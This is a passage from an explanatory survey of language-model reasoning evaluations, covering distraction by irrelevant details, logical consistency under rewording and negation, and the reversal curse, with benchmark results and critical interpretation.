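Other tests have found larger effects, mostly in smaller models or in other languages:

- *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to generated arithmetic problems. All six models got worse as the number of statements rose, and they got worse faster on problems that needed more steps. At one level of difficulty, GPT-4.1, which does no hidden reasoning, fell from 26% to 2%.
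- *BanglaMATH* (2025) used school problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when the problems included two irrelevant details.
- *DAGGER* (2026), also on Bangla problems, compared ordinary and reasoning models. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points and reasoning models 14 to 20, though the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, is a small model.

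Reasoning seems to help models handle irrelevant details, but not to eliminate the problem in small models. None of these tests included a leading model from the second half of 2026.

### From an average fall to a general claim

GPT-4o lost 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and o1-mini gained 1.5. If a general inability to reason had caused the other models' scores to fall, it should have affected these two as well. Because 21 of the 25 models were small open ones, an average over all 25 mostly reflects the small models' results.

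Averaging over questions also hides differences between models. Suppose two models each fall by 8 points. One has memorised the answers to eight original questions and can't solve them with other numbers, while the other uses the right method on every question but makes slightly more arithmetic errors when the numbers are larger. Only the first supports Apple's explanation, and telling them apart requires each model's results on each question. Phi-2's success rates on the original and new versions differed by more than 80 points for 9 of the 100 questions. Memorised answers would produce such gaps, but so would one lucky answer to an original question that the model usually gets wrong.

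The irrelevant clauses are better evidence for Apple's view, because they lowered the scores of even the strongest models of 2024 by 19 points or more. These drops show a weakness in reasoning only to the extent that careful people would have ignored the same clauses. If Apple released the questions, researchers could test this by giving them to a class of schoolchildren and counting how many subtract the small kiwis.

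## The same question in equivalent forms

Tests of logical consistency change only the form of a question, so the correct answer stays the same. Two statements are logically equivalent if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. A model that gives different answers to equivalent questions has contradicted itself. Changing the numbers in a word problem, by contrast, changes its answer, so a model can fail the new version through an arithmetic error.

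### Ways to rewrite a question

Suppose the original question is "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. Is the street wet?" The answer is yes. The table shows five standard rewritings, using this question where it fits:

| Rewriting | Rule | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | "If P, then Q" becomes "if not Q, then not P" | The rule becomes "If the street is not wet, it is not raining" | Same |
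| Double negation | "P" becomes "not not P" | "Is it not the case that the street is not wet?" | Same |
| De Morgan's laws | "Not both P and Q" becomes "not P, or not Q" | "The shop and the café are not both open" becomes "The shop is closed or the café is closed" | Same |
| Quantifier rewriting | "All are" becomes "none are not" | "All birds have feathers" becomes "No bird lacks feathers" | Same |
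| Answer reversal | "P" becomes "not P" | "Is the street not wet?" | Reversed |

"If P, then Q" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not Q, then not P", because both are false exactly when P is true and Q is false.

Logically equivalent questions can differ in difficulty. Given the rule "if it is raining, the street is wet" and the fact that it is raining, the solver can directly conclude that the street is wet. Given the contrapositive, "if the street is not wet, it is not raining", the solver has to suppose that the street is dry, infer that it is not raining, notice that this contradicts the fact that it is raining, and conclude that the street is wet. People also find this kind of inference harder.

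Reversing a question also needs care, because the answer may not reverse. If all dogs are mammals and an animal is a mammal, the answers to "Is it necessarily a dog?" and "Can we rule out that it is a dog?" are both no, because the animal might or might not be a dog.

### Scores on CRTBench

CRTBench, the benchmark in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (July 2026), contains 350 families of questions, divided equally among seven kinds of reasoning. For each family, Alexander Gu and Alan Chen of the University of Texas at Austin wrote a base question and rewrote it in four ways. They checked the questions and answers by hand. Most families include a passive-voice version as a control, because this changes the wording but not the logic.

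The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Family consistency is the share of families in which a model got all five answers right, so a model that gave five compatible but wrong answers would fail. The columns for individual rewritings count a family only if the model got both the base question and that rewriting right:

| Model | Base question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Reversal | Quantifier rewriting | Passive voice |
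|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
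| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 83.1% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 90.0% | 99.7% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families although it missed only four base questions. Of its 163 failed rewritings, 80 were contrapositives and 54 were double negations. De Morgan's laws caused no errors and the passive voice hardly any, so changing the wording alone rarely mattered. At least 115 of the 139 families failed on just one rewriting. The model passed 88% of all rewritings. If its errors were independent, about 60% of families (0.88⁴) would pass all four, which is close to the actual share.

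Most of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini comes from their reasoning settings. o4-mini always reasons before it answers, while GPT-5.4-mini does so only when reasoning is turned on. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Asking it in the prompt to think step by step raised consistency only to 61.7%, so visible reasoning helped much less than hidden reasoning here.

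Some of the double-negation errors may come from ambiguity in English. "Is it not the case that the street is not wet?" can be a request to confirm that the street is dry, and the right reply would then be "no". CRTBench prints "not" in capitals, which makes the literal reading more likely but does not rule out the other. In the category with the most stacked negations, GPT-5.4 got every answer right in 50% of families without reasoning and 94% with it, so it could usually find the intended reading when it reasoned first.

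### Whether "all" implies "at least one"

High effort lowered GPT-5.4's consistency from 92% to 20% on the 50 families about words like "all" and "some". In each of the other six categories its consistency improved or stayed the same, rising from 85.7% to 97.7% across those 300 families. Overall consistency stayed at 86.6% because the gain and the loss cancelled out.

The loss came entirely from answering "cannot be determined" too often. With high effort, GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions in this category, compared with 5 without reasoning, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. It got the other 131 right, so it never answered "yes" where the key had "no" or the reverse.

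Whether those 119 answers were mistakes may depend on a long-standing disagreement about the word "all". *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), a paper on how language models handle classical logic, explains it with unicorns. In Aristotle's traditional logic, "All unicorns are mammals" implies "Some unicorns are mammals", because the first statement assumes that unicorns exist. In modern logic, the first statement means only that anything that is a unicorn is a mammal. That is true even if there are no unicorns, so "Some unicorns are mammals" does not follow. If a question moves from "all" to "some" without saying that any exist, the answer is "yes" under the traditional reading and "cannot be determined" under the modern one.

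Gu and Chen's paper contains no example from this category, and they planned to release the data only after the paper was accepted. The evidence that the questions depend on this point is therefore indirect. Gu and Chen describe GPT-5.4 as treating valid inferences between universal ("all") and existential ("some") statements as undetermined. Their prompt also told the model that it was a logical reasoning assistant, which encourages the modern reading.

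The modern reading cannot be the whole explanation, because how often GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" depended on the wording. It gave that answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, 26 reversals, 26 quantifier rewritings and 38 double negations, but only 5 contrapositives. If it had applied the modern reading throughout, it should have given that answer equally often to base questions and their double negations. In at least 14 families, it gave a definite answer to the base question but answered "cannot be determined" to its double negation, which is inconsistent under either reading.

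Adding a sentence such as "There is at least one unicorn" to each question would separate the two causes. If GPT-5.4 then gave definite answers, the disputed reading of "all" caused most of the loss. Without that test, the fall from 92% to 20% is good evidence that reasoning effort changes how GPT-5.4 interprets these questions, but only weak evidence that it makes the model less logical.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* provides further evidence that reasoning does not guarantee consistency. It tested 18 models on 493 sets of linked questions, and GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, ahead of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1.

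### Negated questions with open answers

Reversing a yes-or-no question caused few errors on CRTBench, but negation is much harder for models when the question is open-ended. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and on the same questions with a negation added. Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but the models often still answered "Madrid".

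The team built 105,048 examples from six existing benchmarks of facts, logic and questions about images. They made the negated versions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. On average, the models changed their answer in 28.9% to 62.6% of these cases:

| Model | Changed its answer under negation |
|---|---|
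| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% |

When the models did change their answer, the new one was usually of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. They also tended to reuse one alternative, such as "Paris", and failed more often when it was the answer to avoid, as in a question about the capital of France.

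Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models to find out why. In Gemma 3 12B, adding a negation shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question was, and removing that shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift weakened the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened parts that promote other cities. The model was therefore suppressing "Madrid" rather than recalling it in order to rule it out, which is how some psychologists think people handle negation. A strongly supported answer could survive this suppression, which explains why confidence made the errors more common.

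However, few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a helpful reader might assume that the "not" was a typo. Giving the same questions to people would show how often they make that assumption. Also, six of the eight models were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Contradictions in order and kinship

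A model can also contradict itself across three or more answers, none of which looks wrong alone. If it says that A happened before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer is wrong. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) searched for such loops by asking each model to compare every pair of items in a set, in both orders. For each answer, they drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be placed in a line with every arrow pointing forwards.

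The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backwards in the best order found, divided by the maximum possible, which is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 for *N* items. A set of 20 items produces 380 answers and at most 190 backward arrows, so o4-mini's score of 14.7% on one set means that 28 of its 380 answers conflicted with the rest. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the team used an approximation, and the true scores may be slightly lower.

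The table gives scores for putting 20 items in order of date from memory, and error rates for two tasks where the prompt supplied the facts. In the map task, the model learned the distance and direction from each place to the next and had to compare all the places. In the family task, it worked out how 11 people were related from ten given relationships:

| Model | Dates, ancient set | Dates, recent set | Fictional map, east–west | Family tree |
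|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 1.1% | 72.7% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9% | 27.0% | 76.2% | 68.6% |

o4-mini was no more consistent than GPT-4o when it had to remember dates, but far more accurate when it had to combine facts in the prompt. Its contradictions about dates therefore probably came from shaky knowledge and not from an inability to see that "before" works in chains. A model that half-remembers two dates may guess differently each time someone asks it to compare them. GPT-4o, which does no hidden reasoning, had the opposite weakness.

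Even the better models made striking mistakes. In the family task, R1 concluded that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

### Consistency between probabilities

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues tested whether the probabilities a model gives to possible next words are logically consistent. For example, a model that treats "dog" as a plausible way to finish "A golden retriever is a ..." should also treat "mammal" as plausible, because all dogs are mammals.

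The team first converted each word's probability into an estimate of how likely the model is to count that word as a valid ending, since many valid endings have to share the total. If *p*₁ is this estimate for "dog" and *p*₂ for "mammal", the probability that the implication holds is

1 − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)

because the implication fails only if "dog" is valid and "mammal" is not. A model passes if the result is above 75%, which is what it would get by treating both words as coin flips.

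Larger models passed less often. These are the pass rates for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Family | Size | Implication | Chains of two facts | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M → 12B | 79.7% → 45.2% | 81.0% → 40.4% | 18.5% → 19.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1B → 8B | 68.7% → 50.0% | 52.7% → 35.2% | 23.1% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B → 14B | 82.8% → 64.1% | 76.4% → 56.4% | 17.2% → 20.9% |

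The formula can give higher scores to models with less accurate estimates, which may explain part of this decline. A small model that assigns 20% to both "dog" and "mammal" scores 84% and passes. A larger model that assigns 90% to "dog" and 60% to "mammal" is more accurate about golden retrievers, but it scores 64% and fails. Any model that assigns less than 25% to "dog" passes regardless of its estimate for "mammal".

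Richardson and colleagues found that larger models increasingly favoured the specific word over the general one. This preference makes sense given ordinary text, where people are more likely to call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal. The team warns against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners. They also tested models that had completed only the first stage of training, before developers teach them to answer questions or reason at length. The low scores on negation are harder to explain away, because that test requires exactly one of two opposite statements to hold, so a model that rates both as unlikely fails.

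### Logical formulas in words

The best models already score over 95% on older, simpler tests of consistency, according to *LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026). To make a harder test, Chen et al. generated networks of linked statements and worked out every combination of true and false labels that avoids a contradiction. On the hardest of their three tasks, the best of 14 models gave an exactly correct answer 34% of the time.

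Size has a similar effect on puzzles built from very simple rules. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used rules that each offer two options, such as "Ann comes or Bob comes". The question is whether anyone can satisfy all the rules at once. These four cannot all hold:

- Ann comes, or Bob comes.
- Ann comes, or Bob stays away.
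- Ann stays away, or Bob comes.
- Ann stays away, or Bob stays away.

If Ann stays away, the first two rules require Bob both to come and to stay away, so Ann must come. But then the last two rules also require Bob both to come and to stay away, so no arrangement satisfies all four rules. Each rule can also be written as two if-then statements that are contrapositives of each other. For example, "Ann comes or Bob comes" means both "if Ann stays away, Bob comes" and "if Bob stays away, Ann comes". A program can solve any such problem quickly by following these if-then statements.

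The team tested seven open models from early 2026 or before, with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Given sets of contradictory rules, Qwen3-Next 80B correctly called all the five-rule sets impossible, but only 77% of those with 100 rules. GPT OSS 120B's accuracy fell from 92% to 40%. Answers that ran past the output limit counted as wrong, which greatly lowered the score of one of the smaller models.

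Models often answered correctly that a problem was solvable but gave a solution that didn't work. On one type of solvable problem with 50 rules, GPT OSS 120B always answered that a solution existed, but its solution worked only 8% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B classified 88% of the impossible problems as solvable.

The models scored similarly on six fixed templates that turned the rules into statements about teams, letters or locked doors. When a language model rewrote the rules as spy, heist or detective stories, accuracy fell by about 25 points. The stories nearly always preserved the logic, since a second check recovered the original rule from 95% of the story paragraphs at the first attempt. The models evidently had trouble finding the rules in the prose.

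The order of the rules also affected scores, as it did for several models in *SCHEDBench*, although shuffling helped on one type of problem. Copying a set of 50 rules under new names made the puzzle about as hard as adding 50 different rules, and the models rarely identified the copy as the same problem.

### Logic-grid puzzles in ZebraLogic

Zebra puzzles describe a row of houses and give clues about the people who live in them, such as who owns which pet. The solver has to fill in a grid that agrees with every clue. ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,000 of these puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes, according to *In-Place Feedback* (2025), which uses them to study how models respond to corrections. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)ᴹ possible grids, or about 10¹⁷ for the largest size.

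*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that the best official score on the leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7% of puzzles, achieved by o3-mini at high effort. Because o3-mini dates from January 2025, the leaderboard is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The same paper reports 97.9% for a system in which Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, translates each puzzle for a solver.

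Irrelevant clues may make the puzzles harder. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) added five red herrings to each puzzle, and o3-mini solved 42% of the four-by-five puzzles. This is only loosely comparable with the 91.7% leaderboard figure, which covers all sizes, including many small grids.

### Reliability in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency both across related questions and across repeated attempts at the same one. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or sorting a list, grouped into 136 families of one original question and three close variations. The variations test the same skill at the same difficulty, but their answers may differ, so they are not always logically equivalent.

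The team collected six answers to every question. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With six correct answers, the result is 100%. With five, it is 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family multiplies the results for its four questions, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 answers right, four on each question. One wrong answer in 24 is enough to cut a family's score to a third.

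| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all right | Whole family, all 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

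The top five models average about 97% on a single attempt and 85.8% on whole families. If their errors were independent, the whole-family average would be only about 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, so the errors are concentrated in some families.

The errors cluster mainly on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely falls from one to four attempts at the same question, whereas independent errors would have lowered it to 91.5%. It gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time, so asking it the same question again would seldom expose a mistake. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

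Errors cluster much less within families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 93.8% on four attempts at one question. If its failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would score 77.4% on whole families, and it scored 80.5%. When one of the top 12 models failed a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions, and the models often failed the same one. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation and rarely failed the other three. This suggests that the models had the skill and that something specific about that question caused the failures.

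About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on those with images. More reasoning helped mostly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on families that involve arithmetic or following rules, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual families. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false assumption without noticing the detail that made the question different.

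The scores don't measure how often these models fail at everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the top five models' scores on a single attempt. Each volunteer tried a question only once, so there is no human score for 16 correct answers in a row.

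## Facts learned in one direction only

The consistency tests with logic puzzles mostly put the relevant facts in the prompt. When a model must instead rely on a fact it learned in training as "A is B", it often cannot answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this effect. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but it could not name Cruise when asked who her son was.

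### Invented celebrities

To ensure that the facts were new to the models, the team had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then gave GPT-3 further training, called fine-tuning, on these facts. For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings.

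The team then asked about the one-order facts in new words, from both ends:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% score is lower partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. GPT-3 scored zero when asked for a name from its description, and it assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the set. The result was the same for every size of GPT-3, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and for a larger set of 40,000 documents.

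### The same facts in the prompt

As a control, Berglund and colleagues gave the models three solved examples, then put each statement in the prompt and asked for it in the other direction. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, got 97% to 100% right, and the larger ones got everything right. The models could therefore reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. If the prompt contains "A is B", attention can find B and copy the A next to it. After training, the model no longer has the sentence to search, only the small changes it made to the weights, the numbers that determine the model's predictions.

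Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The model answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the prompt contained the whole set of invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on the same text, it scored near zero, even though it only had to choose the right name from four options. This was worse than guessing because the model always preferred names it had been trained to produce.

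Fine-tuned models did better than chance at reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, if the training text also mentions that eagles have wings, the model has another way to infer that an eagle is a bird.

### Celebrities' parents

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

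The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text stated these facts in one order or both. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, and the prompt included an example in which the right reply was "I don't know". Privacy training can't be the whole explanation, since the original Llama models had none and were also much better at naming the parent than the child. A parent's name is also often a poorer clue than a celebrity's name like "Tom Cruise", because many parents of celebrities share their names with strangers.

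### Why next-word training works in one direction

Suppose the training text reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model predicts the film title with Barrington's name already in its context, so training strengthens the prediction of the title from the name. It predicts the name before the title appears, so this text doesn't train it to predict the name from the title.

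Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, give a proof for a very simple model, building on earlier work. Let *Y*(B, A) be a stored number for how strongly seeing A supports B as the next token. After A, the probability of B is

*p*(B | A) = e^*Y*(B, A) / Σ_C e^*Y*(C, A)

where the sum runs over every token C in the vocabulary. Training on "A B" changes only the numbers in this formula, all of which concern what follows A. The reverse question depends on *Y*(A, B), which stays at its starting value of zero. With enough training, the probability of B after A approaches 100%, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, or 1 in 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

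Real models have many layers and learn from many facts at once, so the proof doesn't show that they can never learn to reverse a fact. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that models can learn this in favourable conditions. They trained small models from scratch on next-word prediction and represented each person or thing by a single symbol. The training data included thousands of facts in both directions and others in only one. When tested on the missing direction, the models usually ranked the right answer at or near the top.

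Wang and Sun attribute one-directional learning to how models handle names. A real name consists of several tokens, which it shares with other names. They conjecture that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it produces it, and that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about people with similar names.

### Why "B is A" can be false

Swapping the two ends of a true sentence can make it false. "Alice's child is Bob" does not imply "Bob's child is Alice", and "a golden retriever is a dog" does not imply "a dog is a golden retriever". Jeon and colleagues therefore define the task in terms of relations. If the fact is A *R* B, the valid reverse is B *R*⁻¹ A, where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse relation, such as "parent" for "child". A model that only learned to swap the ends would make a different mistake, producing false statements such as "Bob's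 child is Alice".

The reversed question can also have several correct answers. If a celebrity's mother has four children, a model asked to name her child can answer correctly without naming the celebrity. Berglund's team allowed for this by asking each question ten times. The invented descriptions avoid the problem because each fits only one person.

### Adding practice in the other direction

One remedy is to add the missing direction to the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely, perhaps only in one order. Lampinen's team instead had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, including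 reversals. Adding these sentences to the fine-tuning data raised reversal scores close to those achieved when the facts were in the prompt.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report a method that leaves out the reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 made-up couples, using question-and-answer versions of these sentences:

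- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (Repeated six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two sentences add no new information, but after training that included them, the model answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about 50% of the time, compared with almost never after training on the husbands alone. This happens because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, so the model applies to Bob what it learned about the wife of Alice's husband.

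"Breaking" is too strong a word for this result. The success rate was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long, as many full names are. It also varied between 12% and 55% depending on one training setting. The model often learned to copy the name it was given instead, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The second sentence also trains the model to produce "Alice" as somebody's wife, so the method supplies part of the missing direction.

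### Models that fill in blanks

Some models learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, an early study of the causes, found that the training method mattered: *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives about 80% on reversed questions for GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. Jeon's team fine-tuned newer models on facts in one direction only. These are their scores on a set of facts about real entities:

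| Model | Training method | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Filling in blanks | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Filling in blanks, starting from a next-word model | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next word | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next word | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Next word | 100% | 0% |

Qwen3.5 is a reasoning model, but its score says little about reasoning, because the team capped every answer at 32 tokens.

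Filling the blank in "___ is B" trains a model to predict A from B. That alone does not explain the result, because the reverse question, "B is ___", has the blank on the other side. Jeon and colleagues argue that the training carries over to the reverse question because, in most modern models, a word's position affects how much attention it gets but not what the model retrieves from it. The support that B gives to A is then α × *Y*(A, B), where only the attention weight α depends on position.

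One experiment compared one-layer models that differed only in how they represented position. All learned the trained direction almost perfectly. The model that mixed position into the retrieved content answered 11.5% of reversed questions. The model that used the method common in current models, which rotates the vectors used to compute attention, answered 43.1%, and the one that used a simple adjustment for distance answered 99.8%.

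### One fact or two?

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry asked whether a model that passes the reversal test has stored one fact that it can retrieve in either direction. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and Gemma 3 4B, a model that predicts the next word and was shown a partly blanked copy of each sentence before the full one. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. When the training never blanked out A, both scored 0%.

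The team then compared the models' internal states when answering a question and its reverse. Some difference is expected because the answers differ, but a shared fact should bring the states closer together than the states for unrelated facts, and they stayed far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In BERT, it confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject.

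Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had stored two separate entries, one for each direction. The evidence is suggestive, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries might exist. The conclusion fits Jeon's theory, in which *Y*(A, B) and *Y*(B, A) are different numbers and filling in blanks trains both. Models trained by filling in blanks may pass the test because they were trained on both directions, without inferring one from the other.

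### Current models, reasoning and search

For well-known facts, the gap between the two directions is now small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact only if the model could supply it when completing the original passage. With reasoning off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning raised recall by 12 and 19 points respectively, which reduced the gap from nine points to two.

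These results don't show that the effect has gone, because facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in both orders, which would hide it. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, ruled this out by teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash facts about invented celebrities. Without reasoning, the model failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts. After the team trained it to reason about what it had learned, it did clearly better, but its success rate on a single attempt remained low and far below its score when the facts were in the prompt.

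In one successful answer, the model had to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It listed people it had learned about, recalled what each was known for and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and many others. Reasoning helped because it let the model recall facts in the direction it had practised, from name to description. This works only if the right name comes up, which is much more likely with the 120 names in this experiment than with everyone who has ever lived.

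In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence of a two-way link, but a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can check where Oasis first played, so it can choose correctly with a one-way link.

Reasoning may also help recall in less direct ways. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts helped further, but when the model made up facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. That is a particular risk when it has to check a long list of candidates from memory.

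Search can also get around the problem, because a search engine can find a page from either name and put the sentence stating the fact in the prompt, where even GPT-3 could reverse it. None of these studies tested search on reversed questions, so the remaining failure rate is unknown, and it would depend on whether the search found the right page. Neither search nor reasoning changes what the model has stored, so the failure can return whenever a model answers from memory without reasoning first.

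### A failure of storage, recall or inference

The control experiment is the best evidence that the main fault is not in inference. The model can reverse a fact almost every time when it appears in the prompt, so it has the necessary logic. It fails only when it learned the fact in training. For newly learned facts, the problem seems to be storage, because the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. For well-known facts in current models, the problem seems more likely to be recall, since reasoning recovers many of the missing answers.

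Berglund's team also saw a failure of deduction, but in training. A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a film can say at once who directed it, whereas a model trained to predict the next word stores the sentence without drawing that conclusion. This weakness in how models learn explains how a model can hold a fact and lack its immediate consequence. It is poor evidence about how well a model reasons from facts in its prompt, which is what the planning and scheduling tests measure.

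## Do the failures show pattern matching instead of reasoning?

Critics take failures such as GPT-4's collapse on renamed Blocksworld problems as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model's accuracy falls when the surface of a problem changes but its logic does not.
2. Such a change would not affect a system that reasons.
3. A system that does not reason must be matching patterns.

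If all three premises are true, the model is matching patterns. The premise that accuracy falls was clearly true of GPT-4 in 2023. It is much less true of Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld, and the re-evaluation of *GSM-Symbolic* found that many of the reported falls were too small to distinguish from chance. Whether this premise holds therefore depends on the model and the date. The other two premises are about reasoning itself, so testing newer models cannot settle them.

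### Approximate retrieval

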